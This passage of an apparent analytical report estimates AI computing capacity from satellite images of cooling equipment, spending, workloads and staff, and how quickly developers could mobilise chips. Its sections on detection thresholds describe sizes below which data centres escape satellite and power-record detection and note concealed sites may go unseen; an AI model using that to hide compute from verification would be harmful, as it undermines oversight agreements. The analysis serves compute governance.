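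The error record probably understates the model's errors a little, however, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after comparing it with the reference sites, and a model usually does worse on new cases than on the ones used to tune it. The adjusted model gives between 77% and 118% of the reference values, some of which are themselves estimates, for instance from chip counts. For Colossus 1, the Federation of American Scientists quotes a range of 200 to 500 MW from Epoch AI's calculations. The published capacity of 300 MW falls within that range, but the upper end is two and a half times the lower end.

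Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A tower removes heat by evaporating water, so each of its fans accounts for far more cooling than a fan that blows dry air. In spring 2026 Epoch AI put the site at about 450,000 H100e, which at Abilene's ratio of compute to power would need roughly 370 MW, about a quarter of the first estimate.

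Epoch AI noticed the mistake because the result didn't fit the building, and floor area is a useful check in general. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) goes further and uses floor area, together with the local climate, to predict a data centre's power capacity when that figure is missing. This is reasonable for a national estimate of electricity use, in which errors partly cancel. It is much riskier for a single AI site, because two buildings of the same size can use very different amounts of power, as they do on a Huawei campus in northern China.

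### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined high-resolution images of all three. The roofs in the West and South zones are crowded with cooling towers and chillers. In the North zone, one building has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need much more cooling. Cottier and Bye therefore excluded the North zone, which a model based on floor area would have counted in full.

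That left four apparently complete buildings, for which the cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power. Huawei's documents describe servers designed for training and running large models, which supported the conclusion that much of the campus is for AI. The images alone would have shown only that the buildings use a lot of power.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be condensed water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, coloured ghosts surround the fans because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the turning blades move in between. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The fourth was finished but not yet operating in September 2026. Thermal images may make this step easier in future, since a working data centre stays at a fairly constant temperature all day. The satellite HotSat-2,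 launched in March 2026, can take them at a resolution of 3.5 metres.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also assumes that only about 76% of each building's capacity is in use, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. This lowers the estimate of power in use from 286 MW to 216 MW for all four buildings, and to 170 MW for the three running ones. Huawei's new buildings could easily be fuller or emptier than the local average. If every rack in the three buildings were in use, the compute estimate would rise by almost a third.

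To estimate the number of chips from the power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the models it had been selling about four months earlier. This gives 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100e in total, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The total is plausible because the 910C chips would be only about 11% of those Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, but this is a weak test because the estimate already used Huawei's sales to decide which chips were inside. The doubt about the 910C's 8-bit speed could also halve the total, which would still be within the interval.

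Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye reviewed, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. Yet it has only about 7% as much compute as the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The same power, different compute

The gap in power is smaller than the gap in compute. Horinger's 170 MW is about 14% of the 1,246 MW of IT power that Epoch AI lists for Colossus 2. The share may have been higher when Cottier and Bye made their compute comparison, because the listing seems to include power added since then. The comparison with Abilene is cleaner because its figures date from the same week as Horinger's. Horinger has 21% of Abilene's power but only 8% of its compute.

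The difference comes from the chips. Dividing Horinger's power by its number of chips gives about 1,500 W per chip, including servers and network, and each chip averages 0.72 H100e. A Blackwell chip at Abilene uses about 40% more power but does three and a half times as much computation. A megawatt therefore supports about 480 H100e at Horinger and 1,240 at Abilene. Comparing China and the United States by the gigawatts of their data centres would overstate China's relative capacity in H100e by a factor of more than two.

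Even one company's buildings can differ as much. The five buildings in Google's Omaha plan have the same IT power in Epoch AI's estimate, but not the same chips:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | Compute | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e | 510 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e | 610 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e | 1,410 |
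| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e | 3,850 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e | 5,080 |

The fifth building would have ten times the compute of the first. Epoch AI inferred the chips in these buildings, which no image showed, from estimates of which chips Google had acquired by each date, allowing three months for installation. An operator could also replace the chips in an old building with new ones without changing the cooling equipment outside, if the power stayed the same.

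Newer chips don't always give more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Huawei to open another building at Horinger in early 2028 with chips from its Ascend 950 series, which would raise the site's power by 62% but its compute by only 36%. This may be partly because H100e, the unit of compute, leaves out the 4-bit speed that Huawei advertises for that series.

### How much of the world the database covers

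On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the worldwide total is derived from chip sales and also has errors. Coverage has grown quickly from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported for an earlier version.

Most of the missing 54% has not been deliberately concealed. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mainly in the United States, that opened in 2024 or later. It says the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Analysts can look for these smaller sites when they have a reason to, and some are probably already listed in commercial directories.

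The 46% is also weak evidence of how well satellites can find an unknown site. Epoch AI found most of its sites through news and documents and used images afterwards, so a data centre that nobody has written about is much less likely to be in the database. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can be too generic to recognise. The person who wrote that assessment had worked on Epoch AI's database and so knew the method first-hand. Even for a site in the database, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who uses the chips, because companies often keep their rental contracts secret.

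### The size at which detection fails

The main evidence on small sites comes from an image classifier Joshua Clymer released in 2025, which sorts satellite pictures into data centres and other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. An H100 needs roughly one kilowatt, so 10 MW corresponds to about 10,000 H100e.

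Four sites is a very small sample, since a classifier that found half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in sixteen. The sample also contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real threshold could lie anywhere in that range. The result applies only to one program written by one researcher. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

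In a search of a whole country, a program's false-alarm rate matters as much as its success rate on known data centres. If it wrongly flagged 1% (an invented figure) of a million ordinary buildings, it would produce 10,000 false leads.

The physical explanation for the threshold is more convincing than the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the cooling equipment changes as a facility shrinks:

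| Facility | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else the equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

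Facilities of 10,000 H100e stand out because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. The chips and servers fit into about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, so a facility of 1,000 H100e would normally use chillers like those on a hospital roof. A facility of 100 H100e fits into a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning looks the same from the outside as a shop's.

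Electricity records become less useful in the same way. A data centre draws a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate from 2023 of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is a manageable list. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of other businesses have loads of about that size. A utility might also not share its records with a foreign analyst.

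These thresholds depend on power and cooling, so more compute fits below them as chips improve. A 10 MW site would hold about 4,800 H100e with Horinger's mix of chips, about 12,000 with Abilene's, and about 51,000 with the chips Epoch AI expects in Google's fifth Omaha building. An agreement that relied on satellites to find every cluster above 10,000 H100e would therefore become harder to enforce each year, even if satellite detection got no worse.

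Power limits how large a single undiscovered cluster could plausibly be. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including cooling and other overheads, or about 1.5 GW per million H100e. A hidden cluster of a million H100e, the upper limit Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, would therefore need more power than the whole of Abilene, so the physical evidence supports a much lower limit.

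All these figures rest on the assumption that nobody is trying to hide a facility. Larger facilities can escape detection if they are deliberately concealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. Horinger, at 81,000 H100e, falls within that range. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that concealment has received little study, so their range is closer to informed judgement than to measurement.

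## Estimating from workloads, spending and staff

An analyst who cannot find a developer's data centres can still estimate its computing power from the workloads it runs, what it spends on computing, or how many people it employs. Converting any of these figures into a number of chips requires a factor such as a utilisation rate or a rental price, and the choice of factor often affects the estimate more than the original figure does.

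### China's compute, counted from its uses

ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs, as a check on its own count of chips from supply records. The calculation has four steps:

1. It adds up inference work of all kinds, including chatbots, business software, video generation, product recommendations and surveillance. This work would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips that serve users spend part of their time waiting for requests. ChinaTalk assumes 55% utilisation, so the work needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e.
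3. It adds 128,000 H100e for training, which brings the minimum fleet to about 558,000.
4. It assumes that only 20% of China's whole fleet is operating at any given moment, and 558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

The largest item in the first step is inference for businesses, at about 50,000 H100e. ChinaTalk began with OpenAI's disclosure that around 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and roughly 9,000 used more than 10 billion. It took these minimums as the actual amounts and assumed that one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour:

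$$\frac{200 \times 10^{12} + 9{,}000 \times 10^{10}}{0.8 \times 10^{6} \times 8{,}760} \approx 41{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

ChinaTalk then guessed how much other American providers would add, and put China at 40% of the American total. A figure of 50,000 for China implies an American total of 125,000, and OpenAI's disclosure supports only a third of that total.

The figure for casual users looks too low. ChinaTalk estimates that 300 million people using about 1,000 tokens a day each would need only about 1,000 H100e. At the speed it assumes for businesses, they would need about 15,600. Simple queries may run on smaller and faster models, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold difference. Using the business speed for casual users too would raise the final total by about 5%.

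ChinaTalk is least confident in its estimate of 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial systems, partly because there is almost no public information about military AI. Steps 2 and 4 together multiply every H100e of inference by about nine, so doubling this estimate would add about 400,000 H100e to the total. The method is of limited use for finding hidden capacity because analysts can only guess the size of secret workloads.

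For training, ChinaTalk started with the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek declared for its V3 model and raised them by half, because it thought Chinese developers had reasons to understate their compute. It then assumed several large runs a year at each of five big companies, and added compute for ten mid-sized laboratories, five state or military-linked bodies, and specialised models such as those for video. The training total is 298 million H100e-hours a year, or about 71 of the enlarged V3 runs. ChinaTalk assumes that a training cluster is active for four months a year and 80% busy in those months, so each chip provides 2,336 hours a year and the work needs 128,000 H100e. The 50% increase in DeepSeek's hours is doubtful, since the declared hours fit the size of the model, but removing it would lower ChinaTalk's final total by at most 8%.

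### The effect of the last division

The 20% affects the estimate far more than any of these inputs, because dividing by it multiplies the subtotal by five. Four-fifths of the 2.8 million H100e are therefore chips for which ChinaTalk identified no work. The percentage comes from conversations and from a range that other people have proposed.

ChinaTalk allows a range of 10% to 30% and says each percentage point changes the total by roughly 186,000 H100e. That figure is an average over the whole range. Near 20%, one point changes the total by about 140,000 H100e, but going from 10% to 11% would lower it by about 500,000.

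The calculation also appears to count some idle time twice. ChinaTalk intends the last step to cover chips that are in reserve, in transit, between training runs or not yet fully online. But the figure of 128,000 training chips already accounts for the eight months a year in which they do no training.

The 55% may also count idle time twice, depending on what "operating" means. If a chip counts as operating whenever it is available to users, dividing inference by both percentages is legitimate. If it counts as operating only while it calculates, the analyst should leave out the 55% and divide the work itself by 20%. The inference work is 237,000 H100e, and 298 million training hours spread over a year add 34,000, for a total of 271,000.

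| Share of the fleet operating | Total from the minimum fleet (558,000) | Total from the work alone (271,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million H100e | 2.7 million H100e |
| 20% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.4 million H100e |
| 30% | 1.9 million H100e | 0.9 million H100e |

The same workloads are therefore compatible with totals that differ sixfold. ChinaTalk's central result also implies that China's chips spend about 10% of their time working, which is the bottom of ChinaTalk's own range if "operating" means calculating. Chinese local governments have built computing centres that are little used, which makes a low figure plausible but doesn't show whether 10% or 20% is more accurate.

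Workloads are probably more useful for estimating how much of a fleet is in use when its size is known from other evidence. If China has the 1.9 million H100e implied by its official total, a workload requiring 271,000 H100e would occupy about 14% of that capacity. Part of the rest would be reserve capacity. The share in use could be lower, because Chinese companies do some of this work on chips they rent abroad, or higher, if ChinaTalk missed whole categories of use.

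### From a cloud bill to chips

Spending is better evidence for a developer that rents its compute, because it usually pays for the chips even when they are idle. Epoch AI had no figure for Anthropic's electrical power at the end of 2024 and used spending to estimate the company's compute for that date.

According to press reports, Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. The number of chips at the end of 2024 depends on how fast Anthropic was spending on that date. If its spending grew steadily at 2.7-fold a year, the rate was about $4 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks that more of the growth came late in 2025, and so uses a rate of about $3.6 billion. It divides this by an estimated rental price and the number of hours in a year:

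$$\frac{\$3.58 \times 10^{9}}{\$1.95 \times 8{,}760} \approx 209{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

The 90% interval is 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the total for 2024 by the same price gives 146,000, which is closer to an average for the year and 30% below the year-end estimate.

The price is uncertain too. The hourly price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Anthropic probably paid less, because it signed longer contracts and rented cheaper chips designed by Amazon and Google. But its bill may include services other than chips, which would raise the effective price. Epoch AI allows for a price of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour.

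A price from one year can be badly wrong for another. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour. Dividing this bill by the 2024 price would overstate the number of chips 2.3-fold.

The method works less well for companies that own their chips. One of Google's reported cost categories, which came to nearly $17 billion in 2025, consists mainly of shared AI research but also includes legal, personnel and charitable expenses. Epoch AI puts Google's own cost at under $1 per H100e-hour, less than half what a cloud customer would pay for Nvidia chips. If half of the nearly $17 billion went to compute at that cost, Google DeepMind would have had more than a million H100e for research alone, which Epoch AI thinks may be too high.

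Financial accounts can show how a developer divides its compute between uses, which a chip count cannot. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, around half of its compute spending. Epoch AI therefore assigns about 900,000 H100 equivalents to that work.

### Anthropic's bill and its gigawatts

For the end of 2025, Epoch AI converted the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo into chips. It estimates that about half of this power supplied Amazon's Trainium2 chips, at roughly 750 H100e per MW, and the rest supplied Nvidia and Google chips, at nearly 980. The average is 865 H100e per MW, which gives Epoch AI's total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

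Anthropic had about 75% of OpenAI's power, but its cloud bill was only 42% as large. The published numbers allow a rough test of the possible reasons. Besides cheaper chips and late growth, Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may be less efficient or that the two companies' accounting may differ. Efficiency explains a small part of the gap, because converting power into compute lowers Anthropic's share from 75% to 68%. Steady growth in both companies' spending explains even less, since it would put Anthropic's spending rate at about 44% of OpenAI's by the end of 2025. To have 68% of the compute at 44% of the cost, Anthropic would have had to pay about 35% less than OpenAI per H100e-hour.

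If Anthropic's bill grew steadily, it would have reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by the end of the year, or $1.03 per H100e-hour for 1.19 million H100e. Long contracts for Nvidia chips cost more, at $1.30 to $1.60 in August 2025. Amazon's and Google's chips may have been that much cheaper, but it seems more likely that the discount was smaller and spending jumped late in the year.

Epoch AI describes only one accounting difference in detail, and it makes the puzzle slightly worse. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to serve its models to their own customers, about 10% of its total, while OpenAI did not pay for the equivalent compute at Microsoft. Under OpenAI's accounting, Anthropic's share of spending would have been lower than 42%.

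Evidence from the data centres favours the power figure. Amazon's campus in Indiana, reportedly built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e probably served Anthropic as well. If Anthropic had only 42% as much compute as OpenAI, its total would have been about 0.7 million H100e, and these two sites would account for nearly all of it. But Anthropic also rented significant numbers of Nvidia and Google chips, so its total was probably well above 0.7 million.

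### Rebuilding a headcount

Staff numbers are a much less direct guide to compute. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised his AI laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Epoch AI could not use the claim to estimate the laboratory's compute, because it did not know which staff Meta counts as researchers. The promise may also cover only the compute researchers use for experiments, not full training runs or inference.

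A declared headcount usually covers the people on a developer's payroll. It can leave out contractors who prepare data or maintain the machines, and engineers who work for the parent company. A Chinese developer may also draw on state institutes and partner universities whose researchers are not counted as its employees. These omissions need not be dishonest, but they make it difficult to compare two laboratories' headcounts.

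Outsiders can identify some of the missing people from published papers. In a 2025 paper, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, collected 223 names from DeepSeek's first five papers. They looked up 211 of them in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and recorded their publications and citation counts.

Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update added two papers and brought the pool to 356 authors. They knew the institutional affiliations of 271. Of these, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and 80 had been affiliated with an American one at some point. Thirty-one people appeared on all seven papers.

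The 356 names don't give DeepSeek's headcount, because a pooled list keeps people who have left and can grow even while the staff shrinks. It also misses employees whom DeepSeek didn't credit, and some authors may work for a partner. The core group, made up of people who co-wrote every paper, is better evidence of what DeepSeek can do. A new paper can remove people from this group but cannot add any. Johnston and Zegart found that its size had held steady over the year, which suggests that DeepSeek kept nearly all of its most experienced people.

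Career records, such as profiles on professional networking sites, can help fill the gaps in author lists. In an invented example, an analyst has identified 200 authors at a laboratory and finds that 120 of them, or 60%, have profiles naming it as their employer. If the analyst finds 300 such profiles in total, the laboratory has about 500 employees (300 ÷ 0.6). This method assumes that uncredited staff are as likely to have a profile as authors are, which is probably untrue for secret or military work.

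Job advertisements are better evidence of what a developer plans than of how many people it employs. An advertisement for engineers who can run clusters of a particular chip suggests that the developer has those chips or expects to get them. But one advertisement can fill twenty posts, or stay online after the company has stopped hiring.

### Whether staff limits the use of compute

The total number of employees probably does little to limit the size of a single training run. DeepSeek's core group is small, and a run on ten times as many chips does not need ten times as many engineers. DeepSeek's reported failure to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that experience with the hardware matters more.

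Staff may limit progress more in the research around these runs, such as choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting results. The best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

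If METR is right that progress at Anthropic sped up when AI took over some of the research labour, then that labour had been limiting what Anthropic could get from its compute. But outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

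Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents to an earlier survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI tools had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. This suggests that working three times as fast doesn't produce three times as much value.

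A large gain for individuals is still compatible with a modest one for the company. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a process gets faster. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If 55% of the work gets done twelve times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole goes about twice as fast. The other 45% might consist of waiting for training runs to finish or checking what the AI has written. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

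### Agents as a substitute for staff

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so 30,000 agents running continuously operate for as many hours as about 126,000 full-time employees work.

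However, hours are a poor measure of what agents achieve. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. The figures come from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in showing how much its models could do.

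An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives some idea of how much an agent can do in an hour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked on an open-ended problem in AI safety research for a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of a gap in performance, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. If the researchers worked 80 hours between them, they closed more of the gap per hour than the agents did. This comparison somewhat overstates the researchers' advantage, because the last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close. The agents succeeded partly by working ten times as many hours, and a developer can add agent hours far more quickly than it can hire people.

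Headcount is therefore becoming a weaker limit on what a developer can do, especially when the developer has capable models and spare compute. A developer with weaker models gets less from the same number of agents, so a rival's agent count would not be comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research is done by AI and how they allocate their compute. Both disclosures would help an analyst more than a staff total, if someone outside the company could verify them.

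Agents run on the same chips as everything else, so it matters how a developer allocates its compute. In the April experiment, each agent-hour cost about $22.50. At that rate, running 30,000 agents all year would cost about $5.9 billion, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's reported planned compute spending for the second quarter of 2026, annualised. The real share is probably smaller, because agents that mainly write code need fewer experiments. But an analyst who assigns all of a developer's chips to a training run and also credits the developer with the work of thousands of agents counts some chips twice.

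## How much capacity could be mobilised, and how soon

A developer that wants more computing power for research can divert chips from serving customers within days. Ending its leases to other companies takes months, and building and filling new data centres can take a year or more. An estimate of mobilisable compute therefore needs a deadline, and the analyst needs to know what limits the release of each group of chips.

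Leading developers probably have few idle chips, so most of the computing power they could mobilise quickly is already in use for other work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. GPU rental prices had also risen about 30% by May 2026.

### From customers to research

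OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 make a convenient example, because the company split its compute about evenly that year between research and serving customers. Suppose that in an emergency it kept a fifth of its customer service running and moved the other 80% of those chips to research:

$$1.74 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8) \approx 1.57 \text{ million H100e}$$

The 80% is an assumption. OpenAI's research compute would grow 1.8-fold, from 0.87 million H100e, without a single new chip.

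Anthropic would gain less, because it already uses more of its compute for research. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of that and free users at most 7%, which leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. If Anthropic moved 80% of the compute that serves users to research, its research compute would grow only 1.4-fold. The percentages are shares of spending, so they match shares of compute only if all the chips cost about the same per operation.

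Lost revenue is the main limit. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in those six months from customers who cost $2.4 billion to serve, or almost $7 for each dollar spent serving them. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* gives revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter alone, so turning away 80% of that business for 90 days would cost about $9 billion. Anthropic would do better to rent extra chips at several times the usual price, if any were available. A commercial race is therefore unlikely to make a developer turn away its customers, though a government order or a decision to break an agreement might.

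A developer also does not control some of the chips that serve its customers. These may include the tenth of Anthropic's compute that cloud companies use to offer its models.

Moving chips to research doesn't put them all into one training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes how developers spend most of their research compute on experiments and other work before the final run. A developer could stop the experiments, but the freed chips might be in different buildings or of different makes. Anthropic's software distributes its workloads across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, which makes it easier to move whole jobs. Splitting one training run between chips with different speeds and links is much harder.

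Meta's record suggests that a single training run may use only a small share of a developer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned about 830,000 H100e at the end of 2024, including a new cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its leading models. The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s, about 4% of the total. Meta was not in an emergency and could surely have used more, but an analyst would have little evidence for assuming that a developer can put 90% of its chips into one run.

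### A parent company's other chips

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory can draw on their parent companies. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 allow a rough division of both fleets:

| Use of the chips | Google (million H100e) | Meta (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI laboratory and its models | 1.58 | 0.89 |
| Other internal uses, such as advertising | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Outside cloud customers | 1.11 | – |
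| Owned but not yet running | 1.56 | 0.59 |
| Total | 4.98 | 2.31 |

Meta's laboratory probably also rented about 90,000 H100e. DeepMind's share of Google's running chips could be between 32% and 67%, and the Meta laboratory's share of Meta's between 33% and 81%.

The chips in the second row could be reassigned the fastest, since they aren't under contract to outside customers. But Meta uses most of its share to choose posts and advertisements for a business that earns over $200 billion a year. It could presumably run older, smaller recommendation models for a few weeks at a modest cost, but switching them off would be very expensive.

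With some assumptions about how much Google could release, its stock becomes a schedule:

| Time allowed | Source | Assumption | Added (million H100e) | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | DeepMind's existing compute | All of it | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Weeks | Other internal uses | 80% released | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| 3–6 months | Chips not yet running | All installed | 1.56 | 3.73 |
| 3–6 months | Outside cloud customers | Half released | 0.56 | 4.29 |
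| 1 year | New purchases | Stock grows 2.25-fold, 69% of it running | 2.75 | 7.0 |

Google could mobilise about 2.2 million H100e within weeks, less than half of what it owned. The figure for one year is higher than the whole original stock. The running total covers all of DeepMind's purposes, including serving its models to users, so less would be available for research. The growth rate in the last row is how fast the world's stock of chips would grow in 2026 if sales kept to their recent trend.

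### SpaceX's leases

Leasing out idle chips can make them harder to recall as reserve capacity. SpaceX described its May 2026 agreement with Anthropic as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX's own AI laboratory was moving its training to the newer Colossus 2. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the agreement a 180-day lease and said SpaceX had asked for the short term so that it could take the compute back if its own needs rose sharply, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). The 180 days fit the prospectus terms, which let either company give 90 days' notice after the first three months.

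The companies have since made recall slower. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, compared the two companies' filings. The terms Anthropic disclosed in October prevent either company from giving notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, and the notice period is still 90 days. If SpaceX had decided on 1 December 2026 to take back all the chips, it would have had to wait until early April for the first group and the end of May for the rest. An analyst relying on Musk's account from May would have expected all of them within three months.

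The amended agreements also cover more compute. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, two and a half times the original rate. At June's price of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, that would pay for roughly 800,000 GPUs. Google's lease has a much higher price per GPU, at $920 million a month for 110,000, and at that price it would pay for about 370,000. Either number would be a large part of SpaceX's fleet. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.8 million H100e by early 2027, in addition to about 280,000 at Colossus 1.

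SpaceX told American securities regulators in June that it could easily move the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if the agreements ended. The claim is plausible while chips are scarce, but SpaceX made it to argue that its business didn't depend substantially on Anthropic. The revenue is now harder to give up, because SpaceX reportedly makes more than half its money from renting out compute (Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*).

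The contract limits only what SpaceX can do lawfully. SpaceX runs the buildings, so it could cut off a tenant almost at once if it were willing to pay damages and lose its reputation as a landlord. Anthropic can use the same chips today but may lose them within months. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, notes that Google can also leave its lease on 90 days' notice from 2027, so SpaceX might get some chips back without asking for them.

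### Chips waiting for power, and new deliveries

Millions of AI chips have left the factory but are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were likely in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The remaining 4 to 8 million H100e exceed the combined compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI laboratory.

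Chips not yet in use are a poor reserve for a sudden crisis, because most are already being prepared for use and their owners have every reason to hurry. Some are in transit or at a server factory. Others need electricity, cooling or repairs that a chief executive can't supply just by giving an order. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months. The cloud company CoreWeave had cut its hardware installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025, so a determined operator can shorten the wait when the building is ready.

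An operator short of electricity could also replace old chips with new ones. By Epoch AI's power figures, a megawatt runs about 690 H100s or 480 GB200s, and the GB200s have the computing power of about 1,210 H100s. The swap would raise computing power by about three-quarters, if the building could cool the denser racks.

The fastest known construction took three to four months. SpaceX claims in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its share sale, that it brought the first cluster of Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first cluster of Colossus 2 in 91, compared with about two years for a typical 100 MW data centre on an empty site. The comparison favours SpaceX because Colossus 1 is in a converted factory. SpaceX also had the chips, and it used gas turbines on site to get power quickly. A developer without an empty building and a stock of chips would probably take much longer.

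Chips are often the slower part. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. According to UA.News, $125 billion to $150 billion of the planned spending reserves capacity that will arrive only between 2028 and 2031. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters finding that Anthropic either couldn't cancel about 80% of an earlier planned total or would have to pay it whether or not it used the compute. Such contracts are stronger evidence of future capacity than a press release, but they don't ensure that the buildings will be finished on time.

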